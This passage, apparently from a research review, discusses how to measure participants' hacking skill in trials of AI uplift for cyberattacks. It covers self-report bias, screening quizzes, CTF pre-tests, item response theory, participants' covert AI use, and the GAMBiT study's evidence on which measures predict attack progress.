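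People also differ in confidence, so self-ratings can rank them in the wrong order. A participant whose true level is 4 out of 10 but who claims 7 will rank above one whose true level is 7 but who claims 6. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct, and researchers would only have to move the cut-off. Confidence might also affect how people use AI, for example how carefully they check its output, so a difference in uplift between self-rated tiers could partly reflect confidence instead of hacking skill.

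Paying participants gives people a reason to lie about their skills. Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina (2024), in *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, paid the survey company Qualtrics about $62 per participant to find professional software developers. Of 2,380 people who claimed to meet the criteria and came from a region with places left, 1,556 (65%) failed a basic programming check. Serafini and colleagues also describe a comparison of recruitment platforms by Tahaei and colleagues, in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers reported the most programming experience but did worst on the screening questions.

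Even small payments can attract fraudulent survey responses. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, describe a health survey that had received 73 responses in seven months. After its researchers began offering a $5 gift card, 2,440 more arrived within three days, and the researchers discarded all of them as fraudulent. Ryan and colleagues found little sign of fraud in unpaid surveys. But a hacking trial that needs hours of work from each participant can't easily avoid paying them.

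Participants can also understate their skill. If a trial has paid places for novices, a skilled hacker has a reason to claim to be one. In the control group, such a person would probably succeed without AI, which would raise the novice tier's control result and make the AI look less useful to novices. A skill test offers little protection, because anyone can fail it on purpose.

### How to get more honest answers

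The simplest remedy is to hide what the researchers are looking for. Applicants who see an advertisement for "expert hackers" know what to claim. Researchers can instead list many kinds of technical work on the recruitment form and ask applicants which they have done in the past year, without indicating which answers qualify. Votipka and colleagues went further and told respondents that the study was about software development in general, so that nobody would exaggerate their security skills to make a good impression. They revealed the real purpose at the end and let respondents withdraw their answers, which nine did in the first round.

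Researchers can also decide who gets a place before asking detailed questions about skill, and ask those questions before assigning anyone to an arm. Participants then no longer gain anything by exaggerating. Researchers should tell them that their answers won't affect their pay or their chance of getting the AI.

Asking participants how many recent, unaided break-ins they have done leaves less room for exaggeration than asking them to rate their skill. Feigenspan and colleagues also suggest including overlapping questions to check for careless or dishonest answers. In their data, the 1-to-10 rating correlated at 0.63 with the comparison with classmates and 0.70 with experience in object-oriented programming. Very different answers to these questions would therefore be a reason to check a participant's responses more closely, but this would miss anyone who lied consistently.

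### Short questions that expose false claims

To catch people who lie consistently, researchers have to ask questions that only a skilled person can answer quickly. Danilova and colleagues tested 16 such questions on 249 people in *Do you really code?* (2021) and recommended six. The questions had to be easy enough not to annoy real programmers, but hard for anyone else to guess or look up. Among self-described programmers whose skill the researchers had not verified, 42% scored lower than every programmer whose skill they had verified.

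Danilova and colleagues also paid non-programmers to try to pass the screening questions, since an applicant who wants a paid place will search for the answers. They recommended time limits to make searching harder. Some plausible ideas did not work, including a question that used an invented programming language to catch false claims.

One of the better questions shows a short function that reverses a piece of text and asks for its output. Verified programmers got it right 94% of the time and non-programmers 7%. If 40 of 100 applicants to a trial could program, about 38 programmers and four non-programmers would pass, so 90% of those admitted would be programmers.

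The same question does more harm than good when hardly anyone is lying. Ryan and colleagues used two of Danilova's questions and two attention checks in an unpaid survey of 1,048 developers, and excluded 86 people who failed at least one. Three researchers later reread everything those 86 had written. All three agreed that 40 could have stayed, and at least two would have kept 74. They had no independent proof of who could program, but the failure rate supports their judgment. Even if all 1,048 had been real programmers, about 63 would have been expected to fail the text-reversal question, and only 51 did. Some probably failed because they worked in languages that look very different from the one in the question. In a hacking trial, a question about memory corruption could wrongly exclude a good web hacker in the same way.

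AI has since made written screening questions much less effective. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues pasted the six recommended questions into five free chatbots. All five chatbots answered five of the questions correctly, and three also got the text-reversal question right. If the 60 non-programmers in the example above all used a chatbot that answered correctly, they would all pass, and only 39% of those admitted would be programmers.

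Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts*, looked for a replacement by testing video and audio questions on 74 participants. The questions revealed the key information bit by bit under strict time limits. Programmers answered the audio questions accurately with time to spare, but non-programmers using ChatGPT struggled to finish in time. This defence may not last, because a tool that processed the audio directly could save the time people spent relaying the question to ChatGPT.

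A live video call is harder to cheat on. Ryan and colleagues consider calls impractical for large anonymous surveys, but ten minutes per person is feasible in a trial with 100 participants who each work for several hours. The interviewer can ask the participant to describe a recent break-in and explain why they tried each step. Calls can also reveal problems that earlier checks missed. Ryan and colleagues cite a software study in which Ebert and colleagues interviewed eight people who had passed screening tests and had to discard six of the interviews.

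All these screening questions concern programming. A hacking trial would need its own questions, which researchers would first have to test on known hackers and non-hackers. Passing would show only that someone had basic knowledge, so ranking participants would take a longer scored quiz or a practical test.

### When self-report is good enough

Self-report works best when the groups differ widely in skill and participants have nothing to gain by lying. Someone who has never attacked a machine and someone who does it for a living will give very different answers to a few factual questions, and researchers can confirm the answers in a short call. A self-rating is also worth collecting to help balance the trial arms, since it takes almost no effort.

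Meta's study and a reverse-engineering trial discussed later used self-ratings to split people with a continuous range of skill into "experts" and "novices", which is much riskier. If people choose among the four labels of the Austrian survey and are never wrong by more than one level, a self-rated "beginner" is truly a beginner or intermediate, and a self-rated "expert" is truly advanced or expert, so the two groups don't overlap. But if researchers split everyone into two groups at the line between "intermediate" and "advanced", people on either side of it can end up in the wrong group. Using only the two extreme labels avoids this but excludes many participants. In the Austrian survey, it would have left ten people out of 29.

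## Pre-test challenges and knowledge quizzes

Researchers can test participants themselves instead of relying on certificates or self-ratings. They give everyone the same pre-test under the same rules before assigning anyone to an arm. The pre-test can be a knowledge quiz about hacking or a practical test in which participants have to break into something. A quiz takes minutes rather than hours, so it is appealing if it measures skill nearly as well as a practical test.

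### What a knowledge quiz shows

Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, used a quiz to decide who could play the attacker in a study of decoy computers. Each applicant answered 10 questions, drawn at random from a pool of 18, on topics such as network scanning and types of attack. They needed seven correct answers to pass. Of the 95 people who took the quiz, 71 passed, with an average score of 8.4, and 48 went on to the main study.

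The quiz is a good way to exclude people who know nothing about hacking. If each question had four options, someone who guessed every answer would pass less than 1% of the time. The quiz works less well for people near the pass mark, since someone who knew five of the ten answers and guessed the rest would pass 37% of the time. The random draw also affects who passes. Someone who could answer exactly 12 of the 18 questions in the pool would know at least seven of the ten drawn only 56% of the time. Drawing questions at random makes it harder for applicants to share answers, but with a pool this small, any two applicants would have five or six questions in common on average.

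The scores would be much less useful for dividing the 71 successful applicants into tiers. They all scored 7, 8, 9 or 10, and one lucky guess is enough to raise a score by a point.

The hacking-game quiz mentioned earlier partly predicted practical performance. In *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games*, 47 people answered five multiple-choice questions and then tried to steal data from a simulated bank. Their quiz scores explained 17% of the variation in their game scores, which rose to 31% when the researchers also scored how certain people were of each answer. The certainty ratings showed that eight people had guessed at least one correct answer and seven were confident in a wrong one. With so few players, some of the improvement may be luck, but certainty ratings take almost no effort to collect.

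The same study shows that knowledge and practical skill can differ. Players averaged 3.9 out of 5 on the quiz but 50 out of 100 in the game. One player with a perfect quiz score tried five wrong flags on the second level, gave up within six minutes and finished with 8 points. Another answered two questions correctly but kept going and scored 79. Hacking involves many failed attempts, and a quiz doesn't measure how people respond to them.

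The most thoroughly tested cybersecurity quiz is probably the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, a set of 25 multiple-choice questions for students who have finished a first course in the subject. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, write that they expected it to be easy to write but were still validating it six years later. They had 36 experts agree on five core concepts, such as identifying vulnerabilities and devising a defence. They then held 26 hour-long interviews with students to find misconceptions they could use as wrong answers. They now recommend giving students the questions without any options and collecting their mistakes, which takes less work.

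*Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) reports how students at 29 colleges did on the inventory, a cybersecurity quiz. The question that best separated strong students from weak ones was about how a law firm could best stop a rival from reading client records on the firm's local network. Many students chose a state-of-the-art firewall, but the correct answer was to disconnect the network from the internet. Cronbach's alpha for the whole quiz was 0.78, which is respectable for a test of this length.

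But a trial shouldn't use the inventory as its only skill measure. Poulsen and colleagues never used it as a pre-test, and most of their students studied computer science at large American universities. Sherman and colleagues say they did not design or validate it for choosing whom to hire, a use that resembles sorting people into tiers. Someone could also answer every question correctly without ever using a hacking tool. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment*, Herman, Huang and colleagues tested a harder version on 193 students. That version would suit a more advanced group better, but it too measures conceptual understanding rather than practical skill.

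### Building a practical test

A practical pre-test should measure the skills that the trial's task requires. If participants will have to scan a network, exploit a flaw in a website, and turn an ordinary user's access into an administrator's, the pre-test needs several small challenges for each of these skills and none for unrelated skills such as cryptography. Researchers can identify the required skills by watching a few experienced hackers complete the task, since the hackers may take a route that its designers did not expect.

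The next step is to write or select the challenges. Reusing old CTF challenges saves work, and their past solve rates give a rough idea of difficulty, although recent rates may reflect AI use. Writing new ones takes longer because someone has to check that each challenge works and has no unintended shortcut. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes a CTF written for this purpose, Cedar Bunny, whose scores correlated moderately with later hacking progress.

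A thorough practical test can take longer than the trial itself. *Do you really code?* mentions a Java programming test by Bergersen and colleagues, who had 65 professional developers spend two days on 19 tasks of 10 to 45 minutes each. It also describes a study of app developers in which Acar and colleagues replaced a short programming task with five multiple-choice questions because people complained about how long the task took.

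Researchers then need to pilot the challenges on people like those they expect to recruit, because a pilot on their own colleagues would make the challenges look too easy. Pilot results can also help improve the questions. *Initial Validation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (2019) describes a first round of testing with 142 students, after which the team rewrote the weaker questions. In that round, 10% of students correctly answered a question about replay attacks, in which an attacker resends a captured message. After the revision, 32% did, and the question better separated strong students from weak ones. Different students took the two versions, so the rewriting may not explain the whole change.

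Challenges that everyone or no one solves should usually be removed, because they don't help rank participants. Poulsen and colleagues use the common rule that between 20% and 80% of people should get an item right. They also check that each item's correlation with the total score is above 0.2, meaning that people who get it right tend to score higher overall. If stronger participants do worse on a challenge, it is probably flawed.

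Researchers shouldn't apply the 20% rule mechanically. Suppose a pilot includes 80 novices and 20 experts, and 14 experts but no novices solve a challenge. The overall solve rate is 14%, so the rule would remove the challenge even though it separates the two groups very well. Small pilots also give imprecise estimates of solve rates. If 4 of 20 people solve a challenge, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. One very easy challenge is also worth keeping as a warm-up, to confirm that everyone can connect to the test and submit a flag.

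To set the time limit, researchers can let pilot participants continue past the planned limit and record when each one succeeds. If 11 of 12 eventual solvers finish a challenge within 30 minutes and the last takes 70, a 30-minute limit misses only one solver. If only six finish in time, the results mostly reflect speed, which is useful only if speed also matters in the trial. Researchers should also check very short attempts. Poulsen and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 15 minutes on their quiz, because reading the questions takes about that long.

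Scoring partial progress helps researchers distinguish between people who fail at different points. The bank game in *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games* had six levels, worth between 8 and 23 points each. Players could give up points for hints or skip a level, so someone stuck on the second level could still show what they knew about the fourth. Researchers should set the points for each step before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the scoring to produce neater skill groups.

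### How precisely a few challenges measure skill

Even a well-made test gives only an estimate of someone's skill, and the Rasch model is a simple way to work out how good the estimate is. It places people and challenges on the same scale. If a person has ability θ and a challenge has difficulty b, the chance that the person solves it is:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals a challenge's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% when their ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% when it is one unit below. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers can set zero wherever convenient, such as at the cut-off between two tiers.

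Suppose a pre-test has three challenges, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a participant has an ability of 0.

| Difficulty (b) | Chance of solving, P | Information, P × (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| Total | | 0.552 |

The last column measures how much researchers learn about this person's ability from each challenge. They learn the most when the result is hardest to predict, and little when the challenge is so hard that the person will almost certainly fail.

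The standard error, the typical size of the error in the ability estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Here it is 1/√0.552, or about 1.35. With an error this large, the test can't reliably distinguish someone with an ability of 0 from someone at −1.35, who would solve the middle challenge 21% of the time, or someone at 1.35, who would solve it 79% of the time.

Suppose the cut-off between novices and experts is at 0, and the researchers class anyone who solves at least two of the three challenges as an expert. A participant with a true ability of 1, well above the cut-off, would still be classed as a novice 27% of the time. With 15 challenges, all with a difficulty of 0, and a requirement of eight solves, this would happen only 3% of the time, and the standard error at the cut-off would fall to 0.52.

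The improvement comes partly from the number of challenges and partly from their difficulty. For a person at the cut-off, a challenge with a difficulty of 2 provides 42% as much information as one with a difficulty of 0, so researchers would need more than twice as many. Using many challenges takes time, since 15 challenges of 20 minutes each take five hours. A trial with a single cut-off should therefore use many short challenges with difficulties near it, while a trial with three tiers needs some near each of its two cut-offs.

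Participants don't all have to take the same challenges. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) explains, for a face-matching test, that item response theory models estimate ability separately from the particular items a person took. Researchers can start everyone on medium challenges, then give harder ones to those who succeed and easier ones to the rest. But they first need good estimates of each challenge's difficulty, which a pilot of 20 people can't provide.

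The Rasch model also assumes that every challenge is equally good at separating strong people from weak ones, an assumption that real tests break. Poulsen and colleagues found that it was wrong for the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, so they used a model that gives each question its own "discrimination", which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. Discrimination ranged from 0.37 to 1.47. A question's maximum information rises with the square of its discrimination, so the maximum for the best question was about 16 times that for the worst. They also tried a third model that allows for guessing, but 354 students were too few to give a stable result. Most hacking trials are smaller, so they will usually have to use the Rasch model or a simple count of solves.

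Guessing is less of a problem in practical tests, but attack chains violate the model's assumption that, for a person of given ability, success on one challenge doesn't affect success on another. Five linked steps therefore provide less information than five separate challenges.

### Reliability, floors and ceilings

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If ability in a group has a standard deviation of 1, and everyone's estimate has the same standard error, then:

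reliability = 1 / (1 + standard error²)

The three-challenge test above has a reliability of 0.35, so about two-thirds of the differences between participants' scores are noise. The 15-challenge test has a reliability of 0.79. Both figures are approximate because the error is larger for participants whose skill is far above or below the difficulty of the challenges.

Reliability depends on the people as well as the test. If the group's skill had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same formula with 4 in place of each 1 would give the three-challenge test a reliability of 0.69, even though it would measure each person no more accurately. A published reliability figure from a mixed group can therefore be too high for a trial that recruits only professionals. Reliability also doesn't show that a test measures the right skill. A very consistent cryptography test would still be a poor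 way to assign participants to tiers in a trial about network attacks.

Floor and ceiling effects make a test useless for part of the group. At the ceiling, people with different abilities solve everything and get the same score. In the longer test, someone with an ability of 3 would solve about 14.3 of the 15 challenges, and someone with an ability of 4 about 14.7. Yet on a challenge with a difficulty of 4, the first would succeed 27% of the time and the second 50%. The ceiling effect doesn't matter if the researchers only want to know whose ability is above 0, but it prevents them from ranking the experts.

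A companion study to the bank game used a four-question quiz for a different game and found a ceiling effect, with 16 of the 20 players getting at least three answers right. The scores did not predict how well players did in the game. Floor effects cause the same problem among novices, since someone who has never opened a terminal and someone who was one command away from a flag both score zero. Partial credit and a few easier challenges help separate them.

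### Practice, fatigue and dropout

Taking a pre-test can make people better at hacking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first and last tests. They chose not to use AI, so they may have been unusually keen to learn, but novices who first use a hacking tool in a pre-test could easily improve in the same way.

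Because both arms take the pre-test, practice doesn't favour either one, but it can still change the uplift. Suppose novices solve the trial's task 10% of the time without AI and 50% with it. If the pre-test teaches them enough to raise the first figure to 20% but doesn't change the second, the uplift falls from 40 points to 30. The trial then measures uplift for novices who have just had some hacking training. To limit this, researchers can test the same skills with different flaws from those in the trial, keep solutions secret until the trial ends, and avoid telling people why their attempts failed. A separate practice session with the test platform is still sensible, because one player in the bank game quit after mistaking an advisory time limit for a strict one.

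Fatigue is easier to avoid. Someone who has just spent three hours on a pre-test will probably do worse on the trial's task, and may rely on AI more than usual. Holding the pre-test on another day solves this, but some participants may drop out in between.

Researchers should expect to lose many participants. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, recruited hackers for three rounds of a two-day exercise in a simulated company network, with a single recruitment for the last two rounds.

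| Stage | First round | Second and third rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | 96 | 238 |
| Passed initial screening | 56 | 147 |
| Completed the skills test | 45 | 103 |
| Passed the skills test | 27 | 73 |
| Completed the exercise | 19 | 42 |

Of the 203 people who passed the initial screening, 55 never completed the skills test. Some may have been too busy, while others may have started it and realised they would fail. If novices are more likely to give up, a trial that needs both tiers will have to invite many more novices than it intends to enrol.

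Participants who drop out after random assignment can unbalance the arms, especially if control participants quit out of frustration at having no AI. A demanding pre-test reduces this risk because some of the less committed people leave before assignment. However, the results then apply only to people patient enough to finish the pre-test.

Low effort is hard to tell from low skill. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) analysed data from 17 of its 22 students. One of the other five was excluded for performing so badly that the researchers inferred a lack of effort. In a pre-test, that rule could remove genuine novices. Activity logs are a safer way to judge effort because they show whether someone who solved nothing spent the hour trying things or left after five minutes.

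### Published solutions and covert AI use

Solutions to old CTF challenges are often online, so a participant can look up the answer instead of working it out. New challenges prevent this, at least until the first participants talk about them. Changing the names and the location of the flaw in an old challenge takes less work than writing a new one, but participants may still recognise the original. Researchers can also give each participant a different flag to detect when someone submits another participant's.

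New challenges do little to prevent people from using AI. The hard problems in picoCTF 2026 were new, and Kearns and colleagues still found the signs of AI use described earlier. A novice with an AI agent could get an expert's score on almost any pre-test that takes an hour or two, and a quiz is even easier to cheat on.

It is less clear how many participants would do so. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of an online experiment's control group used AI despite being assigned to work without it. The researchers had direct evidence for 6%, and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in the length of people's answers after they had left the page. However, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that such submissions were rare overall, although researchers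 routinely approved them. Cheating with AI may be more common in hacking trials than in the average online study, because participants already know how to use the tools and a good score may earn them a paid place.

Participants may not answer honestly if asked whether they cheated. A list experiment can estimate the cheating rate without anyone having to admit it. In a simple version, half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I used AI in this test". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of people used AI. This method needs a large sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a trial with 100 participants would have a standard error of 20 percentage points, as large as the cheating rate in the example. Sehgal and colleagues had 1,996 people answer through lists and asked another 504 directly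 whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the recruitment platform Prolific, regardless of whether the study allowed it.

Software can make cheating harder. The interface in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) blocked copying and pasting, and ended a participant's session after three attempted screenshots. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants worked in full-screen mode and got a warning whenever they switched windows. These controls suit a writing task, but they would get in the way of hacking tasks, where participants constantly switch windows and paste commands. A better option is to provide a remote machine with all the necessary tools, restrict it to approved reference websites, and record what happens on it.

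In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) gave each hacker an identical attack machine and recorded every keystroke, clipboard contents, command history and network traffic. With these logs, researchers could see whether someone explored a website before attacking it or pasted in a finished exploit straight away. But the logs covered only that machine, so researchers could miss someone reading a chatbot's advice on a phone and typing it in by hand.

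Suspicious behaviour on a recording can also have an innocent explanation. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* describes a participant who wrote with hardly any pauses or corrections. The researchers couldn't tell whether this person was a very confident writer or was copying from an AI, so they paid the participant but excluded the data. An expert hacker typing a working exploit from memory would look similar, and excluding such people would remove some of the best participants from the expert tier. Reviewing the recordings also takes time. A two-hour test with 100 participants produces 200 hours of video, although reviewers could watch a random fifth of it in 40 hours.

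In-person supervision is the strongest protection against forbidden tools. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a college experiment in which proctors read the rules aloud, opened three permitted websites on each computer, and noted anyone who used a forbidden tool. Students also reported their AI use in a survey at the end. One of the three sites was Google, so researchers who copied this set-up for a hacking trial would have to decide how to handle AI summaries in search results. If one proctor can watch ten people, a two-hour test for 100 participants needs only 20 hours of supervision, far less time than reviewing all the recordings would take. The bigger drawback is that everyone must travel to one place, which may exclude busy professionals and people in other countries.

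Researchers who can't test everyone in person could test all participants remotely and retest a random sample under supervision. Retesting only those near the cut-off would miss the most successful cheats, who score far above it. A lower score on the retest doesn't prove that someone cheated, however. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that students do much better on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it, but warns that the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. Researchers can learn more by having people explain their solutions, as Kearns and colleagues suggest, much as in the screening calls described earlier.

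## How well each measure predicts hacking performance

A skill measure helps a trial only if people who score well on it also hack well. Researchers check this predictive validity by measuring people's skill and then seeing how far they get in a realistic attack. Few have done so with hackers, because a realistic attack takes days and requires a purpose-built network. The most direct evidence comes from GAMBiT, the project that recruited hackers for two-day exercises. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it to find out whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases. The project also produced data on how to find skilled attackers, because the exercises required them.

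### The GAMBiT screening study

Between July 2024 and March 2025, 61 people each spent two eight-hour days attacking their own copy of a simulated company network. The network had 38 machines, and the only workable route from the entry point to the most protected data ran through 13 of them. Beltz and colleagues scored participants by the furthest part of this route they reached, from rank 1 at the entry point to rank 12. Most participants never got past rank 2.

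All participants had passed Cedar Bunny, the project's own CTF test, and some also held the OSCP. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* compares how well the test and the certificate predicted progress.

OSCP holders scored higher on Cedar Bunny than non-holders (p < 0.001) and got further in the attack (p = 0.002). The second p-value means that if the certificate were unrelated to progress, a gap at least this large would appear in about two of every thousand samples. A p-value alone doesn't give the size of the gap, but in a sample of 61, 0.002 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.39 between holding the certificate and getting further.

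Cedar Bunny scores correlated with progress in the attack at ρ = 0.344. This rank correlation compares the order of participants on the test with their order in the attack. It would be 1 if the orders were identical and 0 if they were unrelated. At 0.344, if one of two participants got further than the other, it would be the one with the higher test score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.55.

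The researchers also checked whether test scores improve predictions of progress once the certificate is known. They used hierarchical regression, first predicting progress from certification alone and then adding test scores. Adding the scores raised the share of variation in progress explained by 5.2 percentage points. Squaring the test's correlation suggests that it would explain about 12% by itself, so more than half of its predictive power overlaps with the certificate's. The 5.2-point gain is also uncertain, because if the certificate alone explained about 15%, a gain this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the test added nothing.

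Whether someone held a certificate, which takes seconds to record, predicted progress about as well as a custom hacking test did. The two correlations are too imprecise to show which measure is better. The test has the advantage of ranking people who have the same certificate status.

Beltz and colleagues also used the test scores to divide participants into an Expert division and an Open division. The Expert division got further (p = 0.0424), but the full scores provide stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.344 in 61 people (p of about 0.007). Comparing the two divisions is weaker evidence because it ignores differences in score within each division.

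### What the test cost in participants

The table combines the project's two recruitment drives.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | 334 | |
| Completed the screening questionnaire | 269 | 81% |
| Passed the questionnaire | 203 | 75% |
| Completed Cedar Bunny | 148 | 73% |
| Passed Cedar Bunny | 100 | 68% |
| Received a date for the exercise | 89 | 89% |
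| Completed the exercise | 61 | 69% |

The test cut the pool of candidates from 203 to 100, because 48 people failed it and 55 never completed it. GAMBiT was recruiting only skilled attackers, so the test was meant to exclude the 48 who failed. A trial that also recruited novices could have kept them, but it would still have lost the other 55.

Some of those 55 would probably have dropped out anyway. In the decoy study by Aggarwal and colleagues, about a third of those who passed the short quiz didn't go on to the main study, which lasted only an hour. GAMBiT also lost 28 of the 89 people who had passed everything and received a date.

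Still, a long test can make a trial less precise if it drives participants away. Suppose researchers want the scores only to balance the arms, and all 55 people would otherwise have taken part. Losing 27% of them increases the chance variation in the result by 37%, while a score with a correlation of 0.344 removes only about 12% of that variation, so the trial would be more precise without the test. A long test is easier to justify if there are more applicants than places, because losing candidates then only means more recruitment work. It is also easier to justify if the researchers want to compare the AI effect between skill tiers, which requires a measure of skill.

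### Why a more varied group would give a higher correlation

All 61 participants had passed both the questionnaire and the test. Selecting people by their scores usually weakens the correlation between those scores and later performance, an effect known as range restriction. Scores vary less among people who did fairly well on a test, so luck, persistence and familiarity with particular tools account for more of the differences in their performance.

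A standard formula estimates the correlation in a more varied group:

R = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the full group divided by the standard deviation in the selected group. If Cedar Bunny scores followed a bell curve among everyone who took the test, and the 61 participants were typical of the 68% who passed, u would be about 1.45.

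| Spread of scores, relative to GAMBiT participants | Expected correlation with progress |
|---|---|
| 1 (GAMBiT participants) | 0.34 |
| 1.45 (everyone who took the test) | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.74 |

A trial that recruits everyone from beginners to professionals might be in one of the lower rows. Range restriction probably also makes the OSCP look less useful than it is. The non-holders in GAMBiT had all passed a hacking test, so the researchers compared OSCP holders with the more skilled non-holders.

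However, the formula assumes that progress rises steadily with test scores at every level. GAMBiT's network was so hard that most people who had passed the test got no further than rank 2, and beginners could hardly have done much worse. Adding beginners to that exercise would therefore raise the correlation by less than the table suggests. A trial that spans the whole range of skill needs a task with early steps that beginners can complete and later steps that stop experts.

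A high correlation across a mixed group can also hide poor measurement within each tier. If the last row of the table were correct, Cedar Bunny would have a correlation of 0.74 across everybody but only 0.34 among people skilled enough to pass it. The first figure would mean that the test separates beginners from professionals, which a few factual questions can often do as well. Researchers who want to rank the professionals need the second figure, so they should report the correlation within each tier as well as overall.

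GAMBiT can't show how well the test works among true novices, because it admitted few if any. Even the weaker participants, who were placed in its Open division, had passed a hacking test, so they could be called novices only very loosely. Other studies in the same research programme have a similar gap. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists one with 420 participants and another with 111, all of whom had passed a test of cybersecurity knowledge.

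### How the psychological manipulations affected the results

Forty-one of the 61 participants attacked a network containing "triggers" designed to exploit cognitive biases. One trigger was a set of accounts with names ending in "-adm" that appeared to have administrator rights but didn't. Another was a note containing login details, which offered a quick but risky alternative to a slower, more reliable exploit. The other 20 participants attacked the same network without triggers and got further (p = 0.0495).

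These manipulations could have distorted the correlation between skill and progress in either direction. Pooling people who faced triggers with people who didn't adds variation in progress unrelated to skill, which lowers the correlation. But IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 3*, a summary of the last round, reports that the triggers tended to affect experts less than novices. That would widen the gap between strong and weak participants and raise the correlation.

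The commands that participants typed support the same conclusion. Participants without triggers aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the route to the target, while those in the last round, who had triggers, aimed 50% at them. Beltz and colleagues found that the size of this difference depended on the participant's division (p = 0.014).

IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 2* reports that the more skilled of the 20 people who faced no triggers also made more progress, so the triggers didn't create the relationship between skill and progress. With so few people, any estimate of its strength would be very rough.

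An AI trial may face the same problem, because giving some people AI also changes how much skill matters. If AI helps novices more than experts, skill will predict performance less well in the AI arm than in the control arm, where people work without AI. Researchers should therefore judge a skill measure by its correlation with performance in the control arm rather than in the whole trial.

### Experience in one area or in many

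*Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* looked at whether experience predicts performance in a defensive exercise. In this study, McClain, Silva and colleagues (2015) at Sandia National Laboratories followed 26 people through a training competition in which teams investigated simulated cyberattacks. Each person rated their experience with six topics and eight software tools, from none to more than three years.

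The sum of a person's 14 ratings had no relationship with the points they earned (a correlation of −0.007), but their highest rating had a correlation of 0.501. This suggests that knowing one area well helped more than knowing a little about many. That makes sense in a team, where colleagues can cover each other's weaknesses. Breadth may matter more in most AI trials, where participants work alone.

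The scoring weakens this evidence. Teams often solved problems together, but only the person who submitted the answer received the points, and 14 of the 26 people submitted nothing. People with a high rating in some area were more likely to submit answers, so part of the correlation may reflect who submitted answers rather than who solved the problems.

McClain and colleagues also built a formula from three of the 14 ratings, and it explained 73% of the variation in points. A trial shouldn't copy that formula. With only 26 people, a model containing all 14 ratings would explain 56% of the variation on average even if everyone had answered at random. The formula also predicts fewer points for people with more experience reverse engineering programs, which is hard to believe.

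Here is how these results compare with the five-question quiz that 47 people took before trying to steal data from a simulated bank. The OSCP figure is a rough estimate from the p-value.

| Measure | Performance measured | People | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP certificate | Progress through company network | 61 | about 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| Cedar Bunny score | Progress through company network | 61 | 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
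| Five-question quiz | Score in simulated bank attack | 47 | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.63 |
| Highest experience rating | Points in defensive team exercise | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| Sum of experience ratings | Points in defensive team exercise | 26 | −0.01 | −0.39 to 0.38 |

The order of the measures in this table is a poor basis for choosing one, because the ranges overlap heavily and the studies used different tasks and different people. The quiz may have a higher figure than Cedar Bunny only because GAMBiT had already excluded everyone who failed its test. A fair comparison would give all the measures to the same varied group before the same attack. GAMBiT's published data could support part of that comparison, since Beltz and colleagues released a spreadsheet of participants' screening answers and test scores, along with records of their commands. The screening questions covered years and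 type of experience, so other researchers could check whether either predicted progress.

### Personality and thinking style

Psychological questionnaires are attractive because they are quick and don't require anyone to hack. GAMBiT participants answered about 50 items on personality, willingness to take risks, resistance to common decision-making errors, and the tendency to think twice before giving an intuitive answer. *Understanding Cybersecurity Skill Levels Through Psychological Measures* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the items that best predicted the 61 participants' scores on a skills test. Grouping participants by their answers to the five most predictive items produced three clusters with significantly different test scores.

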